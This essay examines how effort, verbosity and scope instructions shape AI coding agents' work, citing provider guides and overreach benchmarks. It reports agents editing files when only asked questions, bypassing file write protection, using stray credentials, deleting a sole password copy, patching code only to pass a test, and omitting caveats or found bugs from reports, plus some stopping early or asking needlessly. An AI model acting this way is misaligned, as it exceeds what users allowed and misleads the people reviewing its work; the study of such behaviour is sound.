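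The message Ben received is accurate, but it leaves out almost everything he would want to know before using the code. OpenAI recommends that developers who ask for short answers also specify what the model has to keep. Its sample prompt for GPT-5.6 instructs the model to keep required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and to cut introductions, repetition and generic reassurance first. The sample for GPT-5.2 limits the report on a complex task to a short overview and at most five bullets, covering what changed, where, the risks, the next steps and any open questions. Ben's agent could have described its 14 files within that limit.

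Other brevity prompts are more likely to suppress important caveats. In one sample prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic asks the model to keep disclaimers and caveats short and to spend most of the response on the main answer. This is sensible for replies full of routine warnings, but Ann needs to read a caveat like "I tested only one date format". In another sample, Anthropic tells the model to mention a correction to an earlier statement only if the error would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions. The model then decides which of its errors matter to Ann, and she can't review that decision because she never hears about the errors it dismissed.

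Low effort may remove caveats as well. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes a practitioner's five rounds of experiments, in which Claude Fable 5 solved the same problems by the same method at every effort level. At higher levels, the model spent the extra time on repeated checks and caveats but got no more answers right. The test was informal and used an earlier model than Fable 5.2. But if the pattern holds, two replies of similar length can differ in how honestly they convey the remaining doubt, and the user can't compare them because they see only one.

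An agent can complete the work without the user seeing all of the results. OpenAI warns that a program GPT-5.6 writes to process data could in theory return the right records while the final message omits a required field, citation or caveat. It advises developers to test both the program's output and the message. Many coding tools also collapse the output of commands, and Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1 may run a command to show the user something that never appears on their screen. It recommends telling the model that the user sees at most a few lines of output, so anything they need to read has to go in the reply.

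Short answers can make unfinished work harder to discover. After the one-line patch, "The test passes now" is true, but a reader will naturally assume that the date parser is fixed. A longer message might have mentioned that the faulty function is unchanged, though Ann's 500-word message shows that length doesn't guarantee it. An instruction to disclose what remains helps. One of OpenAI's samples for GPT-5.5 requires the final answer to list completed actions and blockers, and another tells the model to explain why if it can't run its checks. OpenAI doesn't document such a requirement as part of any verbosity level, so a developer who selects "low" has to write the instruction separately.

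## How do users set scope, and how literally do models take them?

Effort and verbosity settings don't specify which files an agent may change or whether it should change anything. Users have to put these limits into words, and how well that works depends on how the model interprets the wording.

Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models of 2025 to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations. In its August 2025 prompting guide, Anthropic warned that customers who liked the "above and beyond" behavior of previous models might now have to request it. Earlier models often did extra work without being asked, and users who didn't want it had to tell them to hold back.

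### Two requests and their rewrites

In the October 2025 version of the guide, Anthropic rates the request "Create an analytics dashboard" as less effective than a longer one that also asks for as many relevant features and interactions as possible and tells the model to go "beyond the basics". A model that takes the short request literally could deliver only three charts. Given the longer one, it might add date filters, an export button and charts that open into more detail.

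The added sentences call for many features without specifying which ones, so the model has to decide what is relevant without knowing who will read the dashboard. A sales manager who needs a weekly comparison by region could get eight features that don't include it. The longer wording also sets no upper limit on the work. If Ann added it to her request to fix the failing test, she would practically be asking the model to rewrite the neighbouring modules.

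In Anthropic's other example, a user asks "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes replies with only suggestions, even if the user wanted the code edited. Anthropic recommends "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. The suggestions correctly answer the literal question, but people often phrase instructions as polite questions, and those who do will need to send a second message. An immediate edit would have been overreach if the user wanted to see some ideas first.

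The recommended wording also changes the task slightly. Improving a function could mean giving it clearer names or removing a bug, but improving its performance usually means making it faster. A user who copies the phrase to get an edit may get faster code when they wanted more readable code.

Both examples are still in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which in November 2026 covered models up to Claude Fable 5.2. The sentence about "above and beyond" is gone, and Anthropic now tells users to ask for anything more than the task strictly requires. It says its latest models in general tend to suggest changes instead of making them, but the guide also has a section on models that do too much.

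### Faithful readings and narrow ones

*Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, a guide from mid-2026, is Anthropic's clearest description of literal instruction following. Sonnet 5 doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests the user never made, particularly at low effort. Suppose Ben asks for a report in five sections and notes beside the first that dates should look like "7 March 2026". Sonnet 5 may use that format only in the first section. Anthropic recommends stating how far the instruction reaches, for example by asking for the format in every section.

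A model can also follow instructions faithfully without reading them so narrowly. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers that a short request for brevity works as well on this model as a list of every habit they want to stop. The same request also keeps Fable 5 from surveying options it won't pursue or writing comments that repeat the next line of code. Fable 5 therefore applies the instruction to cases the developer never mentioned, which is close to what Sonnet 5 avoids. Anthropic presents both behaviors as strengths, so a claim that a new model "follows instructions better" doesn't tell Ann whether it will infer more or less from her words.

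An instruction taken literally can still require a lot of work, as "Correct every date error in this project" does.

A literal reading permits the one-line patch, and Anthropic's guides from August 2025 to November 2026 all warn that Claude can focus on passing tests rather than on a more general solution. Their sample prompt asks for code that works on all valid inputs, explains that tests check a solution and don't define it, and asks the model to report a faulty test or an infeasible task.

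### Are newer models more literal?

The guidance for the models between and after Claude 4 and Sonnet 5 doesn't support a steady trend toward models taking instructions more literally, though those two alone could suggest one.

Some of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.7 is second-hand. *model migration anti patterns*, a checklist for developers, quotes Anthropic's migration guide as saying that the model interprets prompts "more literally", and calls this its main behavioral change. jc-aiwiki's *claude prompting best practices*, a summary of Anthropic's guide as of 17 April 2026, lists literalism as a topic specific to Opus 4.7.

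OpenAI's models have also changed. GPT-5 was proactive, while GPT-6 Astra asks the user more often. According to the blog gu-log (2026), which quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, a model that came between the two, OpenAI warns that detailed instructions from an older prompt can narrow that model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical.

The table gives the date of each model's release or of the guidance on it.

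| Model | Date | What the provider describes | Tendency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Completes ambitious tasks without pausing for approval | Does more |
| Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Follow instructions more precisely; users may have to request extras | Literal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | Sometimes suggests changes when the user wanted edits | Literal |
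| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | November 2025, February 2026 | Tend to add extra files, abstractions and flexibility | Does more |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Interprets prompts more literally | Literal |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Detailed old instructions can make answers mechanical | Sensitive to detailed instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Anthropic lists literal instruction following as a topic for this model | Literal |
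| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Occasionally takes unrequested actions; in rare cases stops early | Both errors |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mid-2026 | Doesn't infer requests the user didn't make | Literal |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Can add steps or redefine the task; may follow reporting limits literally | Does more, but obeys limits |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Sometimes stops or asks too soon; sometimes adds unrequested fixes | Both errors |
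| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Asks where earlier models made assumptions; may stop early | Asks more |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | Differs from Sonnet 5 in "initiative and scope" | Changed, direction unclear |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Differs from earlier models in finishing long tasks, approvals and "caution that builds up" | Changed, direction unclear |

How literally models take instructions has moved back and forth between versions. It is fair to say that the newer model is more literal when comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, but not when comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. The last two rows rest on one-line summaries in Anthropic's overview of its guides. The topic heading "Caution that builds up" suggests that Fable 5.2 can become too careful during a long task, though a heading is thin evidence.

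The table doesn't show a reliable trend over time because the baselines differ. Anthropic compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 but Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, so two models with the same label may behave differently. Its model guides also focus on the behaviors that most often need adjusting, so they might not mention scope for a model that handles it well. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't in the table because Anthropic's overview doesn't list scope among the model's differences from Opus 5, which could mean that scope works well or that nothing changed.

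Several recent models don't fit on a single scale from literal to expansive. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 may apply its own judgment about what a task should be, but may also follow an instruction such as "be conservative" so literally that it reports less than the user wants. Both behaviors make sense if the model obeys the limits in the prompt and uses its own initiative where there are none. Ann could then control Opus 5 quite well, provided she thinks of the right limits.

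Even when the user sets no limit on scope, Fable 5.1 can do too little or too much. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model sometimes ends its turn by announcing its next step, or asks "Shall I apply this?" about a step the user already requested. When it builds an open-ended feature, it may also fix nearby code or add more test files than the change needs. Telling it to be "more literal" could reduce the extra fixes, but getting it to complete requested steps without stopping for approval requires a different instruction.

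### What a scope instruction settles

Since at least October 2025, Anthropic has offered developers two opposing texts for the system prompt. Under "default to action", the model should make changes instead of only suggesting them. If the user's intent is unclear, it should infer the most useful likely action and proceed, using its tools to look up missing details. Under "do not act before instructions", the model should leave files alone unless the user clearly asks for changes, and answer ambiguous messages with information and recommendations.

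Suppose Ann writes, "The date test is failing again." The agent would probably repair the parser under the action text, but explain the fault and wait under the cautious text. If she writes "Fix this failing test" instead, both texts allow the edit and neither limits its size. An agent could rewrite three modules without violating the cautious text, because Ann asked for a change, or make a one-line patch and still follow the action text. The two texts determine whether an agent starts work on an ambiguous message, but users need other instructions to limit how much it changes.

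The following table compares them with other sample instructions from Anthropic and with the two from OpenAI described earlier.

| Instruction | What it settles | What it leaves to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default to action (Anthropic) | Ambiguous messages lead to changes | Which action is most useful, and how large the change is |
| Do not act before instructions (Anthropic) | Ambiguous messages lead to advice | What counts as a clear instruction, and how large the change is |
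| Keep solutions minimal (Anthropic, for Opus 4.5 and 4.6) | No clean-up, new features or comments on code the agent didn't change | Which changes are "clearly necessary" |
| Confirm risky actions (Anthropic, for Opus 4.6) | The agent asks before it deletes files, overwrites shared code or posts messages | Whether an unlisted action is hard to reverse |
| Persist until the goal is complete (OpenAI) | The agent continues unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible | When the goal is complete |
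| Skip tests that mirror the code (OpenAI) | No such tests for small, reversible changes | Which changes have a low impact |

For the failing test, developers could combine the "minimal" instruction with Anthropic's request for a general solution. The agent should then repair the faulty function, because a patch for one date isn't general. It should also leave the neighbouring modules alone, because fixing the bug doesn't require cleaning them up.

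The two texts can still conflict. The request for a general solution covers all valid inputs, while the request for a minimal one rules out error handling for situations that can't occur. Whether the parser can receive "31 February" depends on whether the bank's website checks dates before passing them on, and neither text contains that fact. The agent has to look it up, ask Ann or make an assumption.

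Anthropic's newer texts are meant to prevent both errors. Its sample for Opus 5 instructs the model to complete the request at the scope the user intended, make routine decisions itself, and ask only if different readings would lead to materially different work. If the model sees a better approach, it should mention it briefly and continue with the task as requested. These instructions cover far more situations than "default to action", but they rely on words such as "routine", "materially" and "clearly". Ann might consider the choice of a date format routine in her weekend project but not in the payment system.

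For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends two additions to the system prompt that total more than 400 words, compared with fewer than 60 for "default to action". The first opens with a sentence telling the model that it is working autonomously and that the user isn't watching. Anthropic says this sentence produces much of the effect and should stay as written. It is true for Ben, who is asleep, but false when Ann is at her screen waiting to answer questions. Anthropic also warns that the addition can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A developer who serves both Ann and Ben therefore shouldn't use the same system prompt for both.

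The first addition also makes an exception for when the user describes a problem, asks a question or thinks aloud. The model should then report its findings and stop. Both older texts still apply, but each only to a particular kind of message. The model should explain the failure if the user writes "The date test is failing again", and repair it without further questions if the user writes "Fix this failing test". The model still has to recognise which kind of message it has received, and Ben might well have meant his complaint about the test as a request.

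A separate instruction for Fable 5.1 is meant to limit extra fixes and tests. If the model notices an existing bug outside the task, it should mention the bug in its summary and fix it only if the requested feature can't work otherwise. If the request is ambiguous, the model should implement only the interpretation that the wording and surrounding code most directly support, and state that assumption. The instruction ends with a reminder to implement everything the user requested. Anthropic reports that unrequested additions and test code "drop substantially" with this instruction, with no measurable change in task success.

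This is the most encouraging evidence so far that users can reduce overreach without making the agent stop short more often. A setting that only traded one error for the other would reduce the number of finished tasks. But Anthropic gives no figures, doesn't describe the tasks, and has an interest in showing that its advice works. "Task success" may also miss things users care about. If it means passing a set of tests, it wouldn't reflect the loss when the agent mentions a useful fix in its summary instead of making it.

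A written instruction can also have less effect than the user expects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests the line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic advises developers to delete such lines and lower the effort level instead. This result is about thinking, so it may be weak evidence of whether Fable 5.2 respects limits on edits.

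Other instructions have too much effect. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors, and an order in capital letters to use a tool can make them use it too often. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when". The same instruction can affect models differently, so developers may have to revise old prompts for a new model.

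### How a literal reading can hide bugs

Users can lose something they value even when a model does exactly as instructed, as in Anthropic's code-review example. Many developers have a model look for bugs in new code before a person approves it. To avoid a long list of trivial complaints, they add "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick". Sonnet 5 may examine the code as thoroughly as an earlier model and find the bugs, but leave out those it rates as less severe.

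Developers usually judge such a reviewer by its precision, the share of its reports that describe real bugs, and its recall, the share of real bugs that it reports. Anthropic says precision typically rises on Sonnet 5, while measured recall can fall even though the model is better at finding bugs.

In an invented example, a piece of code contains 20 bugs, four of them severe, and the prompt asks only for severe ones. An older model reports all 12 bugs it finds despite the instruction, plus six false alarms. Its precision is 12/18, or 67%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. A newer model finds 16 bugs but reports only five, the four severe ones and one it wrongly rates as severe, plus one false alarm. Its precision is 5/6, or 83%, and its recall is 5/20, or 25%. The newer model scores much lower on recall even though it found four more bugs.

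Part of the problem is that the prompt limits the review to severe bugs, but recall is measured against all bugs. The newer model found all four severe bugs, so a developer who really wanted only those misses nothing and has six reports to read instead of 18.

Other developers wrote "only report high-severity issues" because an older model reported too many trivial ones, and they relied on that model to ignore part of the instruction. A more literal model follows the instruction as written and leaves out issues they wanted to see. They may also disagree with the model about severity. A date that is off by one day could look minor in the code but might make Ann's payment system charge thousands of customers too early. If the model finds this bug and doesn't report it, Ann won't know unless she reviews the code herself.

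Anthropic suggests telling the model to report every issue with its confidence and an estimated severity, then filtering the list in a separate step, which lets someone inspect what the filter removes. If the developer wants only one step, Anthropic recommends a concrete threshold instead of a word like "important". In its example, the model must report any bug that could cause incorrect behavior, a failed test or a misleading result, and may omit only matters of style or naming. Under that rule, the model would have to report Ann's date bug whatever severity it assigned.

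Anthropic says the fall in recall is "likely" an effect of the developer's setup rather than a decline in the model's ability, but it publishes no test of this explanation. A developer could test it by running the same model on the same code with and without the severity limit. If the missing bugs reappear in the run without the limit, the limit was suppressing them.

### Predictability and unstated wishes

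The main argument for literal models is that users can predict them. Anthropic names precision as the advantage of Sonnet 5's literalism, and recommends the model for carefully tuned prompts and for pipelines, in which software passes the output of one step straight to the next. For example, a company might use a model to copy the dates from 10,000 invoices into a database. If an invoice has the wrong year, a less literal model might correct it, and the record would no longer match the document even though no one had decided to change it. A literal model copies the mistake, and an accountant can find it by an ordinary check.

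Literalness also makes an agent's failures easier to repair. If Sonnet 5 formats only one section out of five, Ben can see the omission and ask for the rest in one sentence. Changes based on an unwanted inference take longer to find and undo, particularly if they affect several files. Because a literal model adds little of its own, a developer who improves a prompt's wording can also expect the improvement to hold the next time the prompt runs.

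The case against is that people can't write down everything they want, partly because they don't know it yet. Thariq Shihipar, a developer at Anthropic, makes this argument in the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026). He uses the term "unknowns" for the gap between the user's description of a task and the actual conditions of the work. Claude has to guess what he wants whenever it encounters an unknown, and longer tasks contain more of them. Shihipar writes that Fable is the first model where his own ability to clarify these unknowns limits the quality of the work.

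In The Decoder's *Anthropic developer shares prompting tips for Fable 5*, Shihipar distinguishes what is already in the prompt from the questions a user knows are still open. Ann could list the open questions about her parser, such as how to treat two-digit years, and answer them before the agent starts. She can't do that with questions that haven't occurred to her. Shihipar notes that such questions may turn up deep in the implementation, and may even show that the user should solve the problem differently.

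Literal instruction following can't answer these questions, because the user's instructions don't cover them. Suppose a week-long software migration involves 200 small decisions, and the instructions settle 20 of them. A model that guesses the other 180 with 95% accuracy still gets nine wrong. If it asked about every one, the user would have to answer 180 questions, and Ben would wake up to find that the agent had stopped at the first. Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 is to ask only when the readings lead to materially different work. That would reduce the number of questions, but it requires the model to recognise which of the 180 decisions matter to this user.

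Anthropic's advice to users differs on how fully they should specify a task at the start. For Sonnet 5, the company recommends stating the task, its purpose and its constraints in the first message, and warns that spreading a vague request over many messages uses more tokens and sometimes lowers the quality of the work. For Opus 5, it also recommends a complete specification at the start. Shihipar, however, describes an iterative process of discovering his unknowns before, during and after the work. The two approaches are compatible if the user can find most of the unknowns early and with little effort.

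The model can help users set the scope. Anthropic suggests giving Fable 5 a hard task and having it define the scope and ask clarifying questions before it begins. For web design with Sonnet 5, a sample prompt has the model propose four visual directions, let the user pick one and build only that. A user who couldn't have described the right design in advance may recognise it among the four. This adds one exchange, which suits Ann better than Ben, unless Ben does it before he goes to bed.

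Users can also explain why they want something, which helps the model guess what else they want. In Anthropic's example, "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can then infer that it should avoid other unpronounceable symbols too. Anthropic gives similar advice for Fable 5, with a template for stating the larger task, who it is for and what they need from the result.

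Ann could write that two colleagues have to approve every changed line in the payment system, so she wants the smallest change that fully repairs the date parser. From this, the model can infer that it shouldn't rename variables or tidy comments, which she wouldn't have thought to forbid. It can also rule out the one-line patch, which wouldn't fully repair the parser. But the result is somewhat less predictable, because the model has to work out what her reason implies.

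## Does changing effort trade truncated work for overreach?

If a single setting governs both how thoroughly an agent works and how long it persists, raising it should leave fewer tasks unfinished but produce more changes nobody asked for. Lowering it should do the reverse. Ann and Ben would then face the same tradeoff providers face in training, except that they could choose among several settings.

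Anthropic gives users of its apps similar guidance. The effort level is too low if Claude misses instructions or stops long tasks before finishing them. It is too high if replies become wordier without getting better, or if "the scope expands past what you asked for". At too high a level, Claude may also reach a correct answer, keep checking it and then abandon it. Anthropic advises users to change the level and see whether the problem goes away.

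Anthropic similarly tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to the request at low effort and that Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes stops early. For Claude Fable 5, it provides a sample instruction against "unrequested tidying or refactoring at higher effort" (refactoring is reorganising code without changing what it does). It also recommends giving Opus 4.7 an explicit checklist at low effort for tasks with several sections, which suggests that the model might otherwise skip some. The Opus 4.7 guidance comes closest to describing both sides of the tradeoff, truncated work and overreach, in one model.

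These observations include no numbers, and they don't rule out that too little effort could also cause overreach. An agent that misses instructions at low effort could miss one such as "change nothing outside the date parser".

### Does more effort finish more work?

On difficult tasks, changing effort usually does trade truncated work for overreach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing from July, gives results by effort level on FrontierBench. This benchmark has 74 hard tasks, many in science and engineering, which agents carry out from a command line. Over five attempts at each task, Opus 5 averaged 25% at low effort, 39% at high and 44% at xhigh. It scored 43% at max, a difference from xhigh that Anthropic considers within the noise. Low effort used 64% fewer output tokens than xhigh.

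A low score doesn't show whether the agent stopped too soon or finished with a wrong answer. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of how agents search with tools, separates episodes in which the agent quit from those in which it reached a limit of 100 actions. Higher effort helped both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 complete more tasks, but the two failed differently at low effort. One model's completion rate rose from 55% to 100% in the basic version and from 10% to 90% in a harder one. Each result comes from only 20 episodes, though differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

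Low effort didn't always save tokens there either. In one comparison, the agent used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium, because the count includes tokens from failed episodes. Ben could therefore lower the effort level to save money and end up paying more per solved task.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on improving how an AI model learns. Nineteen submissions failed, 12 of them at the two lowest effort levels and only one at each of the two highest. All 19 runs ended normally, so a user could not have detected the failures from how the runs ended. The average score roughly doubled, from 0.094 at the lowest effort level to 0.196 at the highest, while the median cost of exploring a task rose from $1.69 to $34.60.

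The most useful finding for Ann is that the agents attempted deeper changes at higher effort. At low effort they mostly adjusted budgets, logging and other settings, and only 8% of submissions changed the learning algorithm. At the highest level, 64% did. *AI4AI-Bench* attributes the better scores to these deeper changes more than to improvements in the quality of each attempt. The benchmark's task calls for such changes, but in a bank's payment system the same tendency could lead an agent to rewrite three modules when the task didn't require it.

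On easy tasks, the effort level may make no difference to the quality of the result. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two programming tasks, and the model earned full marks every time. On the first task, the agent took 9 turns and cost $1.00 at low effort, compared with 18 turns and $1.85 at medium. The researchers warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter, since a task the model already solves perfectly leaves no room for improvement. Fixing a simple failing test may well be such a task, and a higher effort level would then have little truncated work to prevent.

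### Does more effort produce more unrequested changes?

Most capability benchmarks can't show whether changing effort trades truncated work for overreach. When Anthropic introduced the effort setting, its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 plotted accuracy on SWE-bench Verified against output tokens. That benchmark checks whether the repaired code passes its tests, so an agent that also rewrites three modules can still get full marks.

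FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, runs hidden tests on the agent's code and also has a model grade the code's quality, with a penalty for edits outside the task. Its 150 tasks come from real changes to open-source projects. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored highest on the main set, 53.4%, at medium effort, and that its scores fell above high effort. Anthropic attributes the fall to the model making more changes than the tasks required, such as refactoring.

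This is the best evidence that effort increases overreach. The same model scored highest at xhigh effort on FrontierBench, for which Anthropic mentions no penalty for extra work, and at medium effort on the benchmark that penalises it. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic doesn't give the number of out-of-scope changes at each level, and the explanation comes from Anthropic itself. Some of the penalised changes may have been improvements, which Ben might have welcomed.

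*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) counts an agent's actions at four effort levels. It covers 880 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with 110 tasks attempted twice at each level. The table shows three of the levels.

| Measure | Low | Medium | Xhigh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per run | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Actions that read or explore | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
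| Changes to files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Formal tests run | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs that inspected the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

The number of file changes rose by about half from low to xhigh effort. That count doesn't measure overreach, because all eight changes could be to the date parser. Reading nearly doubled, so edits fell from 17% to 15% of all actions.

The last row could matter more to Ann, because an agent that reviews its changes before finishing may notice the ones she didn't ask for, although it may still keep them. The number of formal tests barely changed, and the difference is well within the margin of error. If Ann raises the level to get more testing, she may mostly get an agent that rereads its own edits.

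Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, come closest to testing the hypothesis directly. They took 200 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix to each. They then gave agents the outdated bug report. The right response was to leave the working code alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

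The researchers then varied the effort level of one model, GPT-5.4 mini. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. Unnecessary edits became slightly rarer as effort rose, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the trend could easily be chance. In the main experiment, the same model scored 60.5% at extra-high effort with the same kind of prompt. The two extra-high results differ by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3 points between low and extra-high effort here.

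FrontierCode and this experiment involve different kinds of overreach. In FrontierCode, the task requires a change and the agent makes extra ones. In this experiment, the bug report is outdated, so the code needs no change, and careful checking should reveal that. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents often edited the code without first trying to reproduce the bug, which more thorough work could prevent. But some agents edited the code even after finding that the problem was already fixed, so checking alone isn't enough.

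Higher effort could therefore increase or reduce overreach. A longer run gives the agent more opportunities to make an unrequested change, but better checking could make each action less likely to lead to one. Suppose that every action has a 1% chance of leading to such a change. A run of 31 actions, about the average for Opus 4.8 at low effort, would then include at least one unrequested change 27% of the time, and a run of 54 actions, the average at xhigh, 42% of the time. If better checking at xhigh halved the chance per action, the xhigh figure would be 24%, slightly lower than at low effort. The 1% is invented, and nobody has published the real rates. Without them, we can't tell from the number of actions whether higher effort increases or reduces overreach.

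### Benchmarks of overreach

Several research groups have measured overreach without comparing effort levels. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define an overeager action op as one that meets this condition:

op ∉ A and (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ or ΔΣ_read ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)

A is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. ΔΣ_write is everything the action changes, such as files or running processes, and ΔΣ_read is everything it reads. R_sensitive is a list of private locations, including the folder where many computers keep login keys. An action outside A is overeager if it changes anything or reads something on the list. By this definition, Ann's agent isn't overreaching if it opens the three neighbouring modules to understand them, but it is if it edits them. The extra reading that Opus 4.8 does at xhigh would mostly not count as overreach.

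The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four agents in the researchers' illustration deleted the passwords. When the researchers removed the prompt's statement of what the user had authorised, the rate of overeager runs in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios.

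The agent product that runs the model also made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overeager rate ranged from 1.1% in one product to 27.7% in another. OpenHands, which pauses for user input before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5% across models, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A user who compares effort levels in two products could easily mistake the effect of the product for the effect of the level. *SNARE* (2026) extends this work to 10,000 runs covering 24 types of overeager behavior, four agent products and five models.

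In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) wanted situations that models would be less likely to recognise as tests. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user from there. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each continued every session in three scenarios, for 900 audits in total.

In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, about twice as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model that judged these sessions counted edits to comments and notes as well as to working code. In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a write-protected file, and the three models each bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. In the third, a colleague's login details were available in a nearby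 file, and the models each used them in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Most of the 900 audits got the lowest possible score for overeagerness, so the average doesn't show the large differences between scenarios.

Lim and Neo kept all settings the same, including the effort level. They could extend the experiment by rerunning the questions-only scenario at each of Kimi K3's effort levels. If higher effort increases overreach, the model should change files more often at higher levels, even though the user asked only for an answer.

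Anthropic's measurements have the same gap. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes takes risky actions in coding and computer use without asking first, and describes this as a tendency of the model, not of one effort level. For Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found frequent "scope creep", particularly in coding. The model added fixes, refactoring, tests and new files that users hadn't requested. In every such episode that reviewers read in full, Opus 5 disclosed what it had added, though sometimes only partly.

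Anthropic also used another model to test Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions. Opus 5 scored lower for reckless actions than recent Claude models and more often admitted bad or lazy work. It ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. The testing model could change Opus 5's effort level, but Anthropic reports averages over all sessions, so Ann can't tell whether a higher level would make her agent more likely to delete something or less likely to admit that it skipped a check.

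### Overthinking

Some of the extra work at high effort stays within the task but doesn't improve the result. In 2025, researchers studied this mainly as a threat to accuracy. *The Danger of Overthinking* found that software agents succeeded less often when they tended to keep reasoning instead of interacting with their environment. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presented tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. Both papers studied models that are now several generations old.

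The problem persists in Claude Opus 5. Companies that tried the model before its release told Anthropic that it overthinks and performs worse at higher effort levels. Anthropic's staff also saw it repeatedly reconsider its answers and recheck results it had already verified, especially at higher effort. Anthropic warns that some of this feedback doesn't match its measurements.

Newer studies suggest that agents now spend much of the extra effort interacting with their environment. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts an agent's reasoning and actions into eight categories. As effort rises, the agent can spend a smaller share of its reasoning on drawing conclusions from what it knows, and more on finding information, interpreting it, verifying results and recovering from errors. These shares depend heavily on the task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) likewise found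 that, among ten groups of behavior, evaluation changed the most between lower and higher effort.

When agents explore more, the 2025 problem of thinking instead of acting becomes less central, but they come across more files they might decide to change. More exploration can also distort test results. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* notes that in the original version of the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, a project's history can contain the correct solution. An agent that explores more could find it and appear better at solving the problem than it is.

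Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* that more effort can help on difficult tasks but can also add cost without benefit. The effect depends on the prompt and on the program that runs the agent, so the level at which effort becomes excessive varies by task and product. Both researchers work for the company PointFive. They published their test plan before running their experiments, which makes it harder to select only the convenient results.

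An agent can overthink without overreaching. If Ann's agent checks the repaired parser nine times and changes nothing else, it wastes time and money but leaves her no extra lines to review. Anthropic lists both problems as signs of too much effort, and lowering the effort level may help with both.

### Thoroughness and reach

Thorough work and overreach are easier to understand as two separate questions than as opposite ends of one scale, which is how the hypothesis treats them. The first is how well the agent does the requested work, and the second is how far it goes beyond that work. The failing test has four possible outcomes.

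| | Stays within the request | Goes beyond the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Thorough** | Repairs the faulty date function, tests several formats and leaves the other modules alone | Repairs and tests the function, then rewrites three neighbouring modules |
| **Incomplete** | Adds one line that makes the test pass for a single date | Adds the same line, leaves the function faulty and reorganises the neighbouring modules |

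Ann wants the agent to finish the task without overreaching (top left). If effort only moved agents between stopping early (bottom left) and finishing but overreaching (top right), no effort level would give her that. It would also be impossible for an agent to both stop early and overreach (bottom right), yet an agent can easily waste Ann's time in both ways at once.

Both errors occurred in Opus 5. Outside testers complained that it investigated too little or didn't follow all of their instructions, while the training review found that it frequently made additions nobody had requested. Neither finding includes an effort level, and the two may not describe the same tasks. But a user who sees both problems couldn't tell from Anthropic's list of signs whether to turn the effort up or down.

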